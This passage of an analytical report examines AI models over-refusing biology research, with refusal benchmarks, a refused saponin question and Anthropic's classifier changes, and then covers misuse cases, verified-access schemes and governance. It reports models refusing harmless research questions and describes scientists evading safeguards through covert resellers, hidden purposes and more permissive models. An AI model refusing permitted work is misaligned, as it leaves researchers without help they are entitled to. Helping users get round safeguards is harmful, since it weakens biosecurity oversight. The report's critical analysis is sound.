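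This comparison makes the filters look worse than everyday use would, because the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some. The work comes from LatchBio and American Wetware, two biotechnology companies with an interest in permissive models. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

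*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests with nearly identical wording. Within each set the task is the same and only the target changes, for example a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. The 19 models tested refused from under 1% to about 95% of the requests. Refusals could be predicted from which company made the model, but not from whether that company was American or Asian.

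One measure of how well a model distinguishes dangerous targets from harmless ones is its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without getting any better at spotting dangerous targets. A model's score also rises when it refuses legitimate requests about dangerous targets, which is a flaw in the measure.

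A possible remedy is to let a more capable system examine the biology itself. Wintermute and colleagues found that some agents recognised hazards they had otherwise missed when asked to judge whether a task was safe, but filters blocked so many attempts that the result is only preliminary. LatchBio later reported that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model and that the company found no mistaken ones in its other biology tests, though this is one company's account of one model. SecureBio's tracking shows a possible drawback. The next version, Grok 4.7, refused 88.5% of BioTIER's hazardous questions in early October but about 80% a month later because the outer filter had changed, which suggests that the model's own refusals did not make up for the change.

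A model's general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about what to refuse. In tests reported in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of harmless biological sequences and 83% of toxins. The older Opus 4.8 refused far fewer of the harmless sequences (7%) and only slightly fewer of the toxins (76%).

### The question about soap

In September 2026 Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick compared models on a real research question and published the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. The question was about clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out which microbes are present. Human DNA swamps the result, so laboratories can first break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like plant compound, and then destroy their DNA with an enzyme. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked why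 this works best in salty conditions.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick graded the answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | maximum | 75% | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | high | 75% | $0.61 |
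| GLM-5.3 | high | 70% | $0.30 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | high | 70% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | Refused | $0.02 |

The refusal is hard to defend because the question is about a way to diagnose infections. The rest of the comparison supports only limited conclusions, since one person wrote its single question and graded the answers. The two top grades went to open-weight models on their maximum setting. On the "high" setting, Opus 5 did as well as the best open-weight model, although companies define these settings differently. The results show that open-weight models can be good enough for a demanding question, and much cheaper. They do not show which model is better at biology or how often Opus 5.5 refuses such questions.

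Constantinides and Quick also complain that Claude's filters are erratic. They write that in one week, Opus refused to explain the term *k*-mer (a short, fixed-length stretch of DNA) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Researchers cannot plan a long analysis around a model that may stop halfway.

### No figures on lost research time

No public survey or usage data appears to show how much research time scientists have lost to over-refusal. Marshall and colleagues list how much over-refusal actually harms legitimate users as a question for future work. The available evidence is benchmarks, which count refusals, and complaints, which come from the people most frustrated by refusals.

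Neither can be converted into hours, because a blocked question might delay a scientist by ten seconds if another model answers it, or by several days if an agent fails overnight in the middle of an analysis. Some scientists will also have stopped asking, so the questions they would have asked don't appear in any company's logs. In the invented example above, 10,000 wrongly blocked conversations at ten minutes each would come to about 1,700 working hours for every million conversations, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

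The developers could produce much better figures. They know how many biology conversations their classifiers stop, and they could have specialists review a random sample to estimate how many were harmless. Laboratories could then be surveyed to find out what people did after being blocked. Until then, claims that safeguards are crippling biology, or that they barely affect it, are guesses.

### Anthropic's defence and its adjustments

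Anthropic does not dispute that it blocked harmless questions. When it launched Fable 5, it said it had set the model to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. It said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Fable 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

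The company also argued that holding back Fable 5 until the classifier was more precise would have been worse, because everyone would have waited weeks or months longer for the model, including people with no interest in biology. When the classifier stopped a biologist's question, a capable older model answered it instead, and more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure. The 95% figure is less helpful than it sounds, because it covers all sessions and most people don't ask about biology. The figure could be correct even if the classifier stopped nearly every biologist.

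Anthropic then narrowed the block. On 7 August it announced a retrained classifier that switched about 85% fewer biology-related conversations in its tests, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health, education and clinical care. The change did not cover virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and directed people doing that work to verified access.

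This improvement was not steady across later releases. Opus models had been the fallback for blocked questions, but in September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and biologists who had relied on Opus ran into stricter filters. Opus 5.5's BioTIER score rose in November, after further work on false positives. Over-refusal can therefore return with each more capable model and then decline as the developer refines the classifier, so a score from a single day is a poor guide to what scientists will face a few months later.

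### What the law requires and what companies choose

California's SB 53, like the EU's AI Act, does not require developers to refuse ordinary biology questions. If a company promises in its published framework to use a biological classifier above a certain capability threshold, it has to keep that promise or publish a change to the framework, but it still decides how much biology the classifier blocks. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked risky biological conversations voluntarily.

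Users may find it hard to tell government restrictions from a developer's own. The export controls of June 2026 briefly cut off all public access to Fable 5. After the government lifted them, Anthropic still chose not to give biologists the model's full abilities in their field. Anthropic also decided to keep all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, which may deter laboratories with confidential data.

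Companies have reason to be cautious because they could face a fine, or bad publicity after an attack, and neither law penalises them for blocking a harmless question about saponin. Their main reason to block fewer questions is to avoid losing customers, but academic biologists are a small part of the market.

Regulators could correct some of this without setting an acceptable rate of refusal. The EU's AI Office, for example, could ask companies to report both how often their safeguards block harmless biology questions and how often they block dangerous ones, because asking only about dangerous questions would reward companies for blocking everything. It could also ask them to repeat both measurements after release.

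### Do strict safeguards push scientists to open-weight models?

Critics of strict safeguards argue that refusals drive honest researchers to open-weight models, which refuse less and which no company monitors. The safeguards would then hinder science considerably and protect nobody. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that the classifiers flag as risky to find a backup model, and they identified four good open-weight candidates. But no public figures show how many biologists have switched, or whether refusals were the reason. Some may have switched because open-weight models are cheap, or because a laboratory can run them on its own computers without sending data to anyone.

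Open-weight models generally have weaker safeguards. In the BioTIER paper, they refused at most 47% of the hazardous questions, and all of them were in the lower half of the range. But Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused more requests than any other model in RefusalBench, including 91% of the harmless ones, according to Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* dashboard. It refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous questions. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, so a scientist who switches to an open-weight model can't be sure that it will cooperate.

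A scientist can also switch to another closed model. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions. Over-refusal is therefore a good reason for scientists to leave the strictest company, but they need not turn to open-weight models unless the other companies become equally strict.

The effect on safety depends more on would-be attackers than on scientists. A biologist who asks Kimi K3 about saponin endangers nobody, but an attacker whom Claude refuses can try an open-weight model whether or not any scientists have switched to one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in ability. SecureBio cites this figure and concludes that the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. In the BioTIER tests,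 a single permissive model answered 95% of the hazardous questions.

That conclusion goes a little too far. BioTIER recorded whether the model answered, not whether its answers were correct or useful, and some attackers will give up or make mistakes when the best model refuses. In the earlier calculation, if three in four of the attackers whom a classifier stops can get equally good help elsewhere, the average benefit of stopping one falls by three quarters. Preventing an expected harm of $1 million is then worth $250,000, still far more than the $21,000 it costs users at the 1% error rate. Preventing an expected harm of $10,000 is worth $2,500, which barely covers the cost even at the 0.1% rate.

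Anthropic says it uses retained conversations to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. If biologists who ask difficult but harmless questions stop using its models, the company will have fewer examples to help it distinguish those questions from attacks.

The argument about open-weight models is therefore strongest for questions they already answer as well as the closed model does, because blocking those questions inconveniences scientists and adds almost no protection. It is weakest where a new closed model is clearly ahead, because blocking then delays attackers' access to its abilities. Developers could decide how wide a classifier should be by comparing their model with the best open-weight ones on each blocked topic and removing the block where their model shows no advantage. They would have to repeat the comparison as open-weight models improve. They should keep the narrow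 block on the most dangerous topics whatever the comparison shows, since an attacker may not know which other model to trust.

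## Scientists cut off by Anthropic, and access for verified researchers

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned the accounts of scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons, though it did not claim that any of them meant harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents five such cases. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published this kind of evidence about its own platform before. A classifier cannot determine a user's purpose, so somebody has to decide which scientists to trust.

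### Five cases and a month of activity

Two of the five cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, and the other three involved infectious agents or toxins. Anthropic described those involved as working scientists and withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. All of them had evaded the restrictions on using Claude in certain countries, and some had hidden the purpose of their research.

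One investigation began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic then found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models and used a competitor's more permissive model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the write-ups.

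In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. A customer of another reseller got much more help, using Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus.

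The classifier also blocked little of the work on the two toxin projects. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were skilled and were designing new compounds, mostly with medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official progress reports.

Separately, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many of the scientists behind these efforts it had cut off.

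### What the cases say about risk

The cases are good evidence that scientists linked to some states want American models enough to disguise themselves. They also suggest that classifiers can reduce the help such people get, at least in the areas the classifiers cover. They are much weaker evidence that AI has brought anyone closer to a biological weapon. Anthropic said the cases did not show that Claude's help posed an imminent threat, and it estimated that help by reading conversations, not through laboratory measurements.

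The cases also do not show how common such use is. Anthropic chose its most notable examples, and its 30-day search covered only institutions it already considered suspicious. None of the biology cases involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Outsiders cannot check the company's judgment without knowing the agents and institutions, although Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold them.

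The scientists' good faith would not settle the matter either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a scientist can contribute to a weapon without knowing it, a company has to look at the institution as well as the person. But that reasoning could put any biologist at a state laboratory under suspicion.

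Two experts who read the report before publication drew stronger conclusions than its evidence strictly supports. Andrew Weber, a former assistant US defence secretary, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. However, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were using AI covertly. She also warned that they could hide behind research that looks legitimate, which better describes what Anthropic found.

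Other specialists have worried more about amateurs. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Anthropic's cases involve trained people, some of whom probably already had laboratories and dangerous material, so trials with novices provide little evidence about them.

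In the two toxin cases, Anthropic justified its bans by citing its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to establish that the research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept her account.

### How verified access works

Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. That conclusion suits a company that runs such a programme, but its toxin cases do support it, because no filter could have let through the painkiller research and stopped every harmful use of the same methods. The procedure differs between companies, but generally goes like this:

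1. **Application.** An organisation explains what it wants the model for. OpenAI's *Request access* form asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a named person accountable for safety, procedures for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by insiders.
2. **Proof of identity.** The person who submits OpenAI's form certifies that it is accurate, passes a government ID check and supplies basic business information.
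3. **Vetting.** The company examines the applicant. By May 2025 Anthropic was doing this by hand for users whom it exempted from its classifiers, looking at the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policy and its information security.
4. **Looser safeguards.** An approved user gets fuller answers in dual-use areas. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, its models still block answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.
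5. **Logging and review.** The company keeps watching for abuse. Anthropic considers some retention of conversations necessary, since a single message rarely reveals a pattern.
6. **Withdrawal.** The organisation must promptly remove people who no longer need access, and the company can cut off users who break its rules.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for identity checks in biological AI, points out that banks follow a similar procedure. They verify customers before opening an account, refuse those under sanctions and then monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. The monitoring is essential because a customer can pass an honest identity check and turn to crime later. However, governments decide who goes on a sanctions list, whereas Anthropic chose most of the criteria for its bans itself.

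### The schemes now on offer

OpenAI has several schemes, which differ in who may apply and who pays.

| Scheme | Who may apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Qualified US business customers from April 2026; eligible organisations worldwide since September | A model built for life-science research, at published prices since October |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | Eligible academic laboratories, since October 2026 | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and related tools |
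| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide that build defences against biological threats | Free use of GPT-Rosalind |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Less restricted versions of its services |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

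OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute as early partners in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but did not give the total number of partners. In August, Anthropic had promised biologists a similar route to access.

The larger published numbers are for programmes that make ordinary subscriptions cheaper. By August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 researchers for free ChatGPT access, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It planned to choose the first 10,000 by lottery, and in November it expanded the offer to 200,000 researchers (OpenAI's *Science* page). Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted places. These programmes help with cost, an obstacle for many laboratories, but a free subscription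 does not by itself identify the user to safety filters as a virologist.

To show whether verified access is fair, companies would need to publish how many people apply, how many they refuse and how long a decision takes, broken down by country and type of institution. Publishing these figures would not help an attacker.

### Small laboratories, independent researchers and excluded countries

OpenAI's requirements are sensible, and a drug company already meets most of them because it has a security department, a compliance office and staff who can fill in the form. A professor with a small laboratory may have none of these and may have to rely on university administrators who have never heard of the scheme. The Special Access Program is even harder to enter because applicants have to ask an OpenAI account representative for the form. The academic plan should help laboratories that meet the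 eligibility rules.

Independent researchers have a more basic problem, because most of the criteria concern organisations. Individuals can apply to Anthropic's parallel scheme for security specialists, but only for the tier meant for defensive work, according to the company's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A similar tier for biology could give independent scientists more help with work such as diagnostics, without lifting restrictions on all of virology. To support an application, a biologist with no employer could offer publications, references or a supervised place in an established laboratory.

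The September expansion of GPT-Rosalind removed one barrier for scientists in poorer countries, but others remain. These scientists may be unable to afford a paid service, and a reviewer in California may not know their institution or be able to read its documents. An unsure reviewer will find it easier to approve Stanford than a provincial university in Bolivia. Regional health bodies or scientific academies could vouch for institutions that a company does not recognise.

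Verification does not help a researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve, however good her credentials are. Weber defends strict exclusion on the grounds that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons. But most of the research that Anthropic's search found at state-linked institutions was ordinary civilian science, and broad exclusion denies help to all of it. Exclusion also pushes honest researchers towards the same resellers that the more worrying ones use, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

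The case for excluding institutions with known links to weapons programmes is still strong. A military laboratory can use an innocent researcher's account, and no company can inspect the laboratory's work. Excluding named institutions would be fairer than excluding countries, but it requires better intelligence and can fail if the institution works through a civilian partner.

### Stolen and misused accounts

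A verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, because the company has already relaxed the safeguards on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company approves 500 institutions with 20 users each, and that attackers take over one account in 1,000 every year. On average, they would take over ten of the 10,000 accounts each year. If each institution limited access to the four people who most needed it, the expected number would be two. OpenAI's rule that organisations admit only people with a defined need therefore has a security benefit, though it will frustrate some of the colleagues who are left out.

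Theft of this kind already happens. In one hacking case in the September report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Laboratories can reduce the danger by requiring hardware login keys and allowing access only from approved computers. In 2025 Anthropic was also paying outside firms to search forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

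Technical protection does not help when an approved user misuses her own account. She might share it with a colleague who was refused access, or change projects after approval. Monitoring can detect an abrupt change of subject, but scientists also change subjects for good reasons, so it is sensible to ask her about it before suspending her access unless the case is urgent.

Monitoring can also discourage legitimate researchers. Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and that this gives AI companies insight that governments lack. That insight is valuable if the secret is a weapons programme, but a vaccine company with an unpublished discovery has reason to hesitate before using Claude. Verified users should know who can read their conversations, how long the company keeps them and when it may pass them to a government.

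Verified-access versions have looser safeguards, so they also need separate tests, which GovAI has urged companies to run. OpenAI does some of this testing, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports separate biological evaluations, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments.

### The argument from defence

Supporters of verified access say it does more than limit the damage safeguards cause. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI argues that frontier AI should give an advantage to the people who build society's defences. Its partners include CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures; and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen DNA orders.

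The argument for giving verified researchers access is strongest for work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. A researcher who wants a vaccine to keep working has to work out how the virus might escape immunity. If the best model refuses such questions from everyone, she has to use a weaker one, while a state weapons programme can rely on its own experts. An outbreak adds time pressure. CEPI wants to be able to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days, and a month's wait for approval would take up nearly a third of that. Companies should therefore vet public health laboratories before an outbreak.

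How much defenders gain from the strongest model is less clear. The first GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in a test of research skills. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, GPT-Rosalind's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting the function of RNA sequences. But a scientist in the middle of a project does not know which of ten answers is the best. Vaccines also have to go through clinical trials and manufacturing, where a better initial prediction saves time only if it prevents a failure.

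Much defensive work does not need dangerous knowledge. The Rosalind Biodefense Program accepts projects on epidemic modelling, outbreak monitoring and non-drug measures, which could include better masks or ventilation. A company can support researchers on these projects without letting them ask how to alter a virus. It should reserve the loosest safeguards for people who develop countermeasures and can say which blocked questions they need answered.

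The defensive argument also counts against excluding whole countries. A new disease may first appear in a country whose scientists cannot use the leading models, and a delay in identifying it there would endanger everyone else. An international body that already has access could run urgent analyses for those scientists and pass on the results, without a company having to open accounts in a country it does not trust.

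### Who should decide

For now, AI companies decide who can use their models, under their own usage policies, regional rules and contracts. General law on contracts, discrimination and data protection still applies, and a government can impose export controls, as the United States briefly did in June. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to manage catastrophic or systemic risk but let them choose their users. Neither law gives scientists a right to use a powerful model, or to an explanation or a second review if they are refused.

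Letting the company decide who gets access has practical advantages, because the developer knows what its model can do, sees the suspicious conversations and can suspend an account in minutes. But the incentives that make its filters over-cautious also affect how it reviews applications, so it will tend to refuse too many unfamiliar applicants who bring in little money. A user of the forum LessWrong makes a cruder version of this complaint in *Mythos the rise of AGI*, arguing that biology should not belong only to companies that can pay.

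A government licence would replace companies' private judgments with public criteria, and a court could review the decisions. The FBI's checks for the Select Agent Program are a precedent, and companies could accept that clearance now as strong evidence of trustworthiness. Requiring that clearance of every researcher would work badly, because many computational biologists never handle a listed organism, and American officials cannot easily vet a scientist in Nairobi. A licence would also let a government favour its friends, a danger critics also saw in the June restrictions.

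Universities and research institutes know their staff better than a company or an official does. They could vouch for a researcher, confirm her project and report when she leaves. Small laboratories would avoid much of the paperwork if their university did it for them. But an institution's assurance is little help when the worry is about the institution itself. In Anthropic's grant case, for example, a military institute would presumably have vouched for its virologists.

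The best arrangement would probably divide the work among governments, institutions and companies. Governments would publish the criteria for trusted institutions and a list of excluded ones, with reasons where security allows. Institutions would vouch for individuals. Companies would monitor use and suspend accounts in an emergency. Independent researchers would need another sponsor, such as a scientific society, or they would be worse off than they are now.

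Whichever body decides who gets access will sometimes be wrong, so refused scientists need a way to contest its decisions. The rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which awards free credits after a biosecurity assessment, make its decisions "final and binding". That is normal for a prize, but much harder to accept when a decision could determine whether a laboratory can compete in its field.

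A basic appeal would give the applicant a reason, a deadline and a review by a biologist who had no part in the first decision. If companies worry that explanations would teach attackers how to avoid detection, they could name only the category of the problem, such as identity, location, institution or type of research. That would tell an honest applicant what to correct without revealing how the company spotted the problem. If a company suspects serious danger, it could suspend access before hearing the appeal.

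Appeals would also take little staff time. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply in a year, the company refuses 2,000, and a quarter of those appeal. At two hours each, the 500 reviews would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one specialist's working year. An outside panel would be slower and more expensive, but it could hear the few cases where the company and the scientist still disagree after review, and publish anonymised decisions so that other applicants know what to expect.
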